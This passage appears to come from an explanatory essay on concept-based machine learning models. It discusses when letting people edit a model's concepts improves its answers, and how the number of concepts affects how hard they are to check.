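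But the two tasks differed in both uncertainty and the clarity of their concepts, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The benefit of editing still depends partly on who chose to edit. Concepts helped most against the model's mistakes in the email task, where they were vaguer, which suggests that even imperfect concepts can give people a reason to doubt a wrong answer.

Editing should also work best when people have information the model lacks. Most people can't claim that advantage on a subject like sparrows, but they do have it when the subject is their own interests. Furby and colleagues cite an earlier study of a system that recommends documents, in which people edited the concepts in their own profiles and made the recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate.

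The number of concepts probably matters too. Bogani and colleagues gave both of their tasks only two possible answers and six concepts, a number they chose to keep the mental effort low. The standard bird model has many more of both, and people in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues already struggled to check 32 concepts.
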